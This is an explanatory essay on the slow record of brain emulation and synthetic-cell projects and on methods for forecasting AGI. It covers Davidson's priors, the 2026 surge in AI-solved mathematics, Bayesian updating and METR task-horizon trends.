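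David Dalrymple, who started Nemaload, planned to stimulate living neurons with light thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. In 2011 he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed the dates 2014 and 2020 to OpenWorm's leaders, but the dates match Dalrymple's forecasts, and his project was separate from OpenWorm. Stephen Larson, who coordinated OpenWorm, said in 2015 that it was only 20% to 30% of the way to where it needed to be.

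The projects mainly lacked measurements of how strong the connections between neurons are. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. Electron microscopes show where neurons touch, but they work on dead, sliced tissue. To measure how a living neuron behaves, biologists had to place an electrode on it by hand, and they could manage about three neurons at once, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The Hiroshima team instead let a learning algorithm choose strengths that made the virtual worm react correctly. The result is weak evidence about real worms, since many other sets of strengths might have produced the same reaction.

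Connection strengths also change when a worm learns, for instance, that a certain temperature means food. A model with fixed strengths can't learn this. In 2014 a LessWrong writer proposed a good test, which nobody has come close to passing: train two groups of worms to respond to the same thing in opposite ways, scan them, and see whether virtual worms built from the scans respond differently too.

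Even a connectome that included the strength of every connection would leave out signals that don't travel along the wiring. Worm neurons release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small molecules that can drift to neurons some distance away. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the connectome, largely because of these drifting molecules. As of 2025, no worm simulation included neuropeptides. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections.

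Recording every neuron in a moving worm would help with all of this, but no one has done it. The best recordings cover about half the neurons, for a few minutes at a time. A worm is hard to film, even though it is small and transparent, because it twists into loops and swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of which neuron is which. Researchers have recorded a much larger share of the neurons in a young zebrafish, which has about 100,000 of them, because they can hold its head still.

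One group trained artificial neural networks to predict the activity in recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the underlying biology. The predictions held up for about 20 time steps, or some 14 seconds. The networks' errors fell by a factor of 1.57 each time the data doubled. If that continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take roughly 30 times as much data, from some 8,400 worms. Recording that many worms would be a large but ordinary laboratory task, and it would cost far less than many things biologists already do.

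Lack of money was certainly part of the problem. Dalrymple said that $1 million would have kept his project going, and OpenWorm raised $121,000 from the public in 2014. The timing was also poor, because the fluorescent sensors that researchers now use to watch many neurons at once became good enough only between about 2013 and 2015, after Nemaload had stopped. The writer in Asterisk, who works on the problem, believes the tools now exist to finish copying the worm, which may be right, although Dalrymple believed much the same in 2011.

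### The fly

The fruit fly has received more money and attention. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned this map into a working model in about the simplest way possible. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same threshold and the same rate of leakage. The effect of one neuron on another is:

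strength = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × one constant

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits others, which the researchers inferred from the chemical it probably releases. They adjusted only the constant, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons caused a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to various tastes and touches, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular ones. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that in a fly, unlike in a worm, biologists can learn a good deal about what the circuits do from the wiring alone. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood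 fairly well. The model also can't learn, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is head of engineering, used this model to control a virtual body. In its video, the fly follows a taste trail towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu had reported the same figure two years earlier for the model without a body, and Eon described no comparable test of the fly with one.

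Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A real fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 neurons that run down to the nerve cord, and Eon used a handful of these. Two types steer, one sets the speed, and a few others start grooming or feeding. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each affects the body. The leg movements come from separate software that had already learned to imitate walking flies. The virtual fly also has a simulated visual system, but Eon calls its signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

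The brain model therefore determines when the simulated animal turns, stops and eats, but contributes nothing to the walking that makes the video so lifelike.

Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington had been working on a demonstration of how little such walking can prove, and they rushed it out within weeks. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons into commands for the fly's 42 leg actuators, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies. The sphinx learned to walk very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

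The network between the worm's brain and the fly's legs did all the learning. Brunton and colleagues think that almost any set of connected neurons would have worked as well as the worm's. They conclude that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it inside, so a convincing video is very weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

How far this applies to Eon's fly is harder to say. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to connect the parts, while Eon describes using ready-made walking software and links set by hand. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that without more detail nobody could tell whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu accepted that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer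 to call it an embodied model.

The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley recommends a fairly simple check, which is to scramble the connectome and see whether the behaviour gets worse. At least one fly model has passed a similar test. Turaga and his colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Its neurons came to respond to movement in the same directions as the corresponding neurons in real flies. When they altered the wiring or the signs of the connections, the match broke down.

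More complete maps have appeared since. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a fly's entire nervous system (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, set off a craze in September for making the fly play video games. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the fly that played that rhythm game had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, so much of the skill came from added training that the connectome was irrelevant. Mapping the nerve cord is still an advance, because the cord carries signals from the brain to the neurons that move the legs. Modellers may therefore no longer have to choose those links by hand.

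### Mice and people

The most expensive attempt aimed to simulate a human brain. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said this would be possible within ten years, and in 2013 he secured about €1 billion from the European Union for the Human Brain Project to do it. Many neuroscientists thought the goal unrealistic, and hundreds signed a letter of protest in 2014. The project shifted towards brain atlases and shared computing tools, and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. Asterisk's writer thinks the episode damaged brain simulation's reputation among scientists.

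Markram's earlier Blue Brain Project shows what was wrong with the plan. By 2024 it had produced a detailed model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Since no one had mapped the wiring of that tissue, the modellers placed neurons of the right shapes at the right densities, connected them where their branches passed close together, and removed connections until the totals matched measurements. The model's activity looked realistic in several respects. But as with the Hiroshima worm, many sets of connections and strengths could have produced similar activity, so the match doesn't show that the modellers found the right ones.

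In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. It included almost none of a real brain's detail. The researchers estimated the wiring from a scan of one team member's head, but the scan could not show individual neurons. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections a real one has.

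Zanichelli and colleagues collected the best data available for each of the animals that researchers most often try to model.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map in 2025 | Best recording of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | About half of them |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Scanned but not yet fully corrected | Over 70,000, about once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Those in the top third of the brain |
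| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

Connectomes, or maps of a nervous system's wiring, are quickly getting cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent ones for small animals cost about $100 per neuron. But mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and correcting the software's tracing of one can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the errors.

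Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks the job could take about five years and cost $100 million. Laboratories can use an absorbent polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections. They can also tag each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to follow. A Google program called PATHFINDER cuts the human correction work by a factor of about 80. Even with that reduction, correction would cost between $90 million and $260 million on Wellcome's figures, so $100 million for everything looks optimistic. Elsewhere in the essay Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions, which seems more likely.

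Recording the brain's activity is much harder. Capturing every spike in a mouse's brain would mean taking about 200 readings a second from each of 70 million neurons, or 14 billion readings a second. The best method today takes about two million, 7,000 times too few. It also reaches only the surface, because light penetrates about a millimetre into brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues see no way round this for mammals in the foreseeable future. They hope to use flies and fish to find rules for working out what a neuron does from its shape, wiring and molecules, and then apply those rules to mice. Nobody yet knows whether such rules exist in a usable form.

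Schons expects good emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, repeated that range in May 2026. If those emulations succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He describes these dates as optimistic, and allows another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human. He is much less confident than Dalrymple was about the worm, but a human brain is about 300 million times larger.

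### Cells

Biologists have had more success with bacteria. The J. Craig Venter Institute assembled genomes in 2010 and 2016, but both were derived from natural ones, and the second project showed how poorly biologists understood them. In that project, the institute's scientists first tried to design a minimal genome from what was known about genes, and the cells died. They got a living cell only by disrupting genes one by one to find which it could do without. That cell had 473 genes, and nobody knew what 149 of them did.

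A slightly larger version, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes and divides more normally. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, March 2026) simulates its whole life cycle in three dimensions as it copies its DNA, makes proteins, feeds, grows and splits in two. One 105-minute cycle took six days to compute on two graphics processors, about 80 times as long as the real cell takes. Chance affects each run, but the simulated cells' average division time was within two minutes of the real cells', according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

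This is probably the closest anyone has come to copying a whole living thing in a computer, and it worked largely because the data existed. Biologists can grow billions of nearly identical bacteria and measure what is in them, which they can't do with the connections in a worm's head. But the model averages over the movements of molecules instead of following atoms, and Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images of real cells to constrain the model cell's growth. They could also describe what a gene's product does to the rest of the cell without knowing how to design a substitute for it.

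Building a cell from non-living parts has gone more slowly. On 1 July 2026 Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a fatty bubble whose DNA controls its own copying and the bubble's growth and division. Others had managed these steps separately, but nobody had linked them. SpudCell has 36 enzymes and about 90,000 base pairs of DNA, a sixth as many as the 2016 minimal cell. The group took its genes and proteins from viruses and bacteria. Adamala says SpudCell is "obviously not living".

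SpudCell can't make ribosomes, the machines that build a cell's proteins. Researchers have to supply them from the bacterium *E. coli*, in feeder bubbles that SpudCell absorbs. After five divisions the cells are "limping along", one of the team told Scientific American (*Did scientists just create synthetic life?*). The ribosomes may be wearing out or becoming too diluted. The cells also lose DNA, because their genome is in seven separate rings and they have no way to divide the rings evenly between daughter cells. Only about 30% still have the full set after five generations.

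Ribosomes may be the hardest part of a cell to build. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* explains that each ribosome contains more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, and that about a third of the ribosomes in a bacterium are making parts for other ribosomes. No one has yet made a working ribosome from scratch. SIAT's *Asian Scientists Unveil 10-year Roadmap for Building Synthetic Cells* (2026) gives the timetable of a ten-year plan for a synthetic cell, published in May 2026 by more than 100 scientists in six Asian countries. They aim for cells that make their own ribosomes in years six to ten, or about 2031 to 2036. A cell that did this, and could also evolve as they intend, would meet much of Benson-Tilsen's standard for synthetic life, except that its makers would still have borrowed most of the design.

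### Data, theory and money

More money would have helped the effort to copy the worm, but the Human Brain Project had at least a thousand times what Dalrymple asked for and still lacked the measurements it needed. Spending has worked best where people already knew how to do a task and had to do far more of it, as with mapping the fly's connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress has probably been slow partly because so few people have tried.

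Biologists are short of both data and theory about the worm, and the two shortages are easy to confuse. Anyone who has a language model's file can read the strength of every connection and make a perfect copy in minutes without understanding what any of the connections do. Biologists have no such file for the worm, nor an equivalent of the program that runs the model, since they aren't sure which details of a neuron matter. But if they could measure everything, they might be able to copy the worm with very little theory, as Thornburg and colleagues did with a cell that still has genes of unknown function.

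Theory is essential when something can't be measured or when someone wants a new design. Modellers of the mouse will need it to infer activity that they can't record. The Venter Institute lacked the theory to write a new genome for its synthetic cell, so it trimmed an existing one. The worm, by contrast, has been hard to copy mostly because data are missing.

### Whether the record bears on AI

All these projects tried to copy mechanisms, but engineers built language models without doing so. Artificial neural networks did borrow from biology the idea of simple units with adjustable connections, but that idea dates from the 1940s and required no connectome. Schons, who would like brain emulation to succeed, says that language models process information differently from brains, and he compares them to aeroplanes. AI advanced quickly while the virtual worm was stuck, so the worm's obstacles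 evidently did not hold back AI.

The digital sphinx makes the same point from an engineer's perspective. Training can produce a fly's walk from a worm's brain. That is bad news for biologists, but it is encouraging for anyone who only wants a machine that walks, because the training worked even though the biology was wrong. Another group has trained an ordinary neural network, with no fly wiring, to make a virtual fly walk, fly and turn sharply in the air.

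This weakens Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument that the virtual worm's inability to crawl or eat was one sign that AI lacked some fundamental algorithm. OpenWorm's programmers could have made a worm-shaped object crawl in an afternoon, but they were trying to make it crawl by the same mechanisms as a real worm, and they lacked the measurements to do that.

Someone who expects a long wait could reply that walking is a small part of what a fly does, and that no machine has the full range of abilities of a fly or a sparrow. Perhaps a machine could match a fly's full range only by including much of what evolution put into the fly. This suspicion is reasonable, and even more so for people. But the failed copies are hardly evidence for it, because they would have failed for lack of data whether or not there was an easier way to get the same abilities.

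The record would matter much more if AI companies got stuck. Andregg hopes that emulations will reveal "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented", and some human ability, such as learning from very few examples, may turn out to need one of these algorithms. Progress in AI would then depend on progress in neuroscience, which could take decades, judging by Schons's dates. Emulation could also be a fallback route to human-level intelligence if every other approach failed. On Schons's figures, it might arrive any time from the late 2040s to near the end of the century, though nobody has yet shown that the method works even on a worm.

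For now, AI helps brain mapping more than brain mapping helps AI. AI traces the neurons in new connectomes, which has removed much of the human labour that made a mouse map look absurdly expensive in 2023. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the rest of the work as much, because technicians still have to stain, slice and image tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do it.

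## How long ambitious scientific goals have taken

The attempt to copy a worm is only one research project, and others went much faster. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to turn the wider record into a probability. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learned only how many people were working on AI, how much computation they used, and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should have given, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

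Someone who knows this little about AI can only go by how long other fields have taken to reach their goals. Davidson meant the resulting estimate as a starting point, which a forecaster would then adjust for everything else they know.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident if N is three. Laplace's solution amounts to adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without:

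chance of a sunrise tomorrow = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

After three sunrises, this gives 80%.

To apply the rule to AGI, Davidson treats each year since 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66. It drops slightly with each further failure. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

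That leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same rule gives absurd results for 1956, when there had been no trials. It puts the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, but hardly any ambitious project succeeds in its first year. The result also depends on the length chosen for a trial. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, and if each lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

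### Four inputs and a worked example

Davidson therefore uses a more general formula, which includes Laplace's rule as a special case:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of serious work produces AGI, n is the number of failures so far, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. The forecaster must also choose a start date and decide what counts as a trial.

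If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years of failure follow, the estimated annual chance of success falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the last two results unreasonable, because a century of failure would be somewhat surprising, but not astonishing, if the chance was 1/100 each year. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

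Davidson's main start date is 1956. He also considers 2000, by which time a billion dollars could buy roughly as much computing power as he thinks a brain has. One could even argue for 5000 BC, since people have always tried to save themselves work. That would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but only if a year in the Stone Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights earlier years by how much technology advanced in them, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only about 139 modern years.

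Take one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start in 1956. After 64 failures, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

The 64 failures make little difference. Without them, the chance of success within 16 years would be 16/315, or about 5%. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it won't be built soon. This method gives a chance much below 5% only if someone expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

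The first-trial probability matters much more, as the table shows. Both columns assume one virtual success and a start in 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of starting | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson chose 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, by looking at four reference classes. He calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

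| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious field is explicitly trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
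| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson uses the second class as a check on optimism. He thinks researchers in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expects fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade. A method that gave all ten a high chance would predict far more such inventions than anyone expects. For the third class, he assumes that history contains only two developments as transformative as AGI would be.

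The reference class he trusts most is based on a list of achievements in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*.

| Field | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 1895: electrons and nuclei unknown | 1970: standard model complete | 75 |
| Nuclear energy | 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1951: first nuclear power plant | 21 |
| Chemistry | 1789: Lavoisier defines an element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
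| Genetics | 1927: DNA's role unknown | 1957: link between DNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| Antibiotics | 1900: mostly folk remedies for infections | 1962: most of today's classes on sale | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no controlled powered flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computing | 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: three billion people online | 70 |
| Solar power | 1881: first panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
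| Electrification | 1880: start in the US and Britain | 1960: largely complete | 80 |
| Steam power | 1712: first commercial engine | 1860: 80% of power in the US | 148 |

The average is just under 80 years, which taken at face value would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. But the durations measure different things. The solar panel of 1881 already worked, and the next 136 years went into making panels cheap and common. The period counted for flight ends with the Moon landing, although the Wrights flew in 1903. Nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model, because nobody had conceived of it yet. The list is good evidence that research can change the world within a century, but much weaker evidence of how long a field takes to reach a goal set in advance, which is what the reference class was supposed to measure.

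The list also contains no failures. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* acknowledges that the examples were included because they succeeded, and divides the cautious estimate by three to compensate, but that factor is a guess. The supplement's defence is that researchers would soon abandon a hopeless goal, so a goal that a field has pursued for decades and its experts think feasible is probably achievable. But persistence is weak evidence of feasibility, since alchemists spent many centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested ancient ambitions like this one as another reference class. Unlike alchemists, who had never seen lead turn into gold, AI researchers already have an example of what they are trying to achieve in human intelligence.

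### Nuclear power and fusion

Two goals in nuclear physics show most clearly how much the choice of cases matters. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction four years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, and a reactor in Idaho generated electricity in 1951.

After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, physicists knew they could release energy from fusion, and controlling it looked like the obvious next step. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. British scientists announced in January 1958 that their ZETA machine had probably produced controlled fusion, but withdrew the claim a few months later. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility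 in California finally got more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers had put into the fuel, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

A forecaster in 1955 would have had good reason to put fission and fusion power in the same reference class, since the same governments funded both generously, often in the same laboratories. Fusion has taken longer because engineers have struggled to control the hot gas it requires, whereas enough uranium in the right arrangement sustains a chain reaction at room temperature.

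With one virtual success, Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4% chance (13/312) of a power plant within 13 years of discovering fission, and an 80% chance (299/374) that 75 years of fusion research would not produce one. It therefore fits fusion well but makes fission's quick success look very unlikely. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 21% and 40%, which fits the two cases together somewhat better, but I would not put much weight on two cases picked because they are extreme.

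### Counting researchers or computation

A year in which a few dozen people work on AI is a weaker attempt than a year in which tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore tries another definition, on which a trial is a 1% increase in all the research done on AI so far. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, gets the same forecast as before. Judging from published papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each of its years counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary ones. The 64 failures become about 160 and the 16 years to come become about 40:

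40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 40/499, or about 8%

The chance doubles because the extra attempts matter more than the extra failures, which are still few compared with 300.

On a third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and considered two possible costs for the largest run by then, $100 million and $100 billion. He averaged the results of four ways of setting the chance per trial, some based on biological anchors like Cotra's, and got 11% for the lower cost and 20% for the higher. Companies passed $100 million within a few years, so the 20% estimate is now more relevant.

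| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, counting years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| AGI by 2036, counting research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| AGI by 2036, counting computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| AGI by 2036, combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100, combined | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The combined forecast initially weights the three definitions equally in the central case and sets aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. It then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the forecast reaches a 10% chance of AGI in about 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

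### What a trial leaves out

Changing the definition of a trial moves the central estimate from 4% to 15%, and the history of science doesn't show which definition is right. The idea of a trial is also artificial, because research builds on earlier research. The chance of achieving AGI must therefore have been lower in 1957 than in 2017, but the formula implies it was higher.

Davidson accepts this, and tests models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The yearly chance of AGI in these models starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, it is within a factor of two of the chance in the simple model, because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing and it might be only one. This is a good defence of the simple model for the person in isolation, but anyone who has used an AI system knows more than that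 person does.

The calculation's biggest omission is partial progress. If we rerun the worked example at the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. Between 2020 and 2026, AI went from GPT-3 to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in the calculation this counts only as six more failures. In 2021 Davidson warned that his near-term figures were probably too high because the AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. AI has advanced so much since then that they are now probably too low.

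He also warns that small changes in the definition of AGI hardly affect the method's results, because the reference classes are so vague. This is a problem when the choice of definition determines whether AGI has already arrived.

### When AI does the research

All of these rates come from research done by people. Mathematics is the first field where one can check whether they still hold when AI does much of the work, because someone had measured the earlier rate.

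Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures taken from Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them. The share still open fell by half about every 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson got his figure from this analysis. The data have several biases. For example, people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and a conjecture may become famous because it is hard.

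*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.3 of 100 open problems in six months, so the pace was about a hundred times faster. Bergal used a different list, but within djbinder's list alone the pace was still about 70 times that of earlier decades, when mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year.

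The work was also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release that October of 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company's model fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, at a cost the paper very roughly estimates as $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was usually doing more than finding a single case that disproved a conjecture.

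But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made no publishable progress on more than 90% of them. AI may be quickly solving the problems that suit it, in which case the pace will drop once they are gone. If the pace held, half of the remaining famous problems would be solved within a year.

The old rate for mathematics was therefore a very bad guide to 2026, and a forecaster who had relied on it would have been wrong by two orders of magnitude. It doesn't follow that other sciences will speed up as much. A mathematician needs no equipment, whereas in a laboratory much of the time goes into waiting. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, and nobody can test a fusion reactor before building it. If AI speeds up only part of a project, the overall gain is:

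speed-up = 1 / (share of time unaffected + share affected / factor)

If thinking takes half of a project's time and AI makes thinking 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the project goes about nine times as fast. AI could speed it up further by choosing experiments so well that fewer are needed, but there will still be some waiting for results.

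Theorems may also take a while to help laboratory research. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects mathematical progress to help the rest of science advance eventually.

AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science. It doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, but a large training run can take months and costs a great deal. Multiplying the yearly chance of AGI in the worked example by a hundred, as if AI research had sped up as much as mathematics, would raise it from 1 in 370 to 27%. Under Davidson's researcher-based definition, the chance rises far more slowly, because the definition counts percentage increases in research. Each doubling of all the AI research ever done counts as about 16 ordinary years. Even if AI systems increased that total a thousandfold, the chance of reaching AGI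 along the way would be only about 26%.

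## How forecasters weigh these precedents against AI's own progress

Davidson's 4% is an estimate for someone who knows almost nothing about AI except that nobody has built AGI. People who follow the field have to decide how much to adjust such an estimate. Under Bayes' rule, which Kokotajlo's argument about complicated brains also relied on, they should multiply their starting odds by the probability of the evidence if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI is not near.

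A probability of 4% equals odds of 4 to 96. Suppose AI's progress since 2020 is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The odds then rise to 40 to 96, which is a probability of 40/136, or about 29%. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios, and for 1% and 18%, the ends of Davidson's range.

| Starting probability | Evidence 2 times as likely if AGI is near | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
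|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 4% | 8% | 29% | 81% |
| 18% | 31% | 69% | 96% |

Most of the disagreement is about the ratio. If AGI were ten years away, AI would probably be doing something like what it does now. It is harder to judge how likely the same progress would be if AGI were fifty years away. Someone who remembers that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, without AGI following soon after, may think that AI proofs of famous theorems are also compatible with a long wait. They might set the ratio at 2. Someone more impressed by how many different things one model can now do might choose 100.

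Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice, because a model's gains in mathematics, programming and research come largely from the same improvements in training. If a forecaster gave two of these gains a likelihood ratio of 10 each and multiplied them as if they were independent, the estimate would rise from 4% to 81%, when 29% might be more accurate.

### The length of tasks AI can do

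In 2020 forecasters had few measurements of AI progress that they could extrapolate to AGI, so Cotra based her forecast on biology. Her median now looks too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. Many forecasters have since replaced biological anchors with a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve to the way the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is:

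chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours and an 80% chance of completing one that takes a person 3 hours. The model itself may finish these tasks in minutes.

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a revised set of tasks and got a doubling time of about 197 days for the whole period, but only 131 days since 2023. In May 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

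*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mentions a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. We can get a date from the trend by using one working month, or about 167 hours, as the target. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, it must double 5.75 times to rise from 3.1 hours to 167. That would take about two years at the faster rate and three at the slower, reaching the target in mid-2028 or mid-2029.

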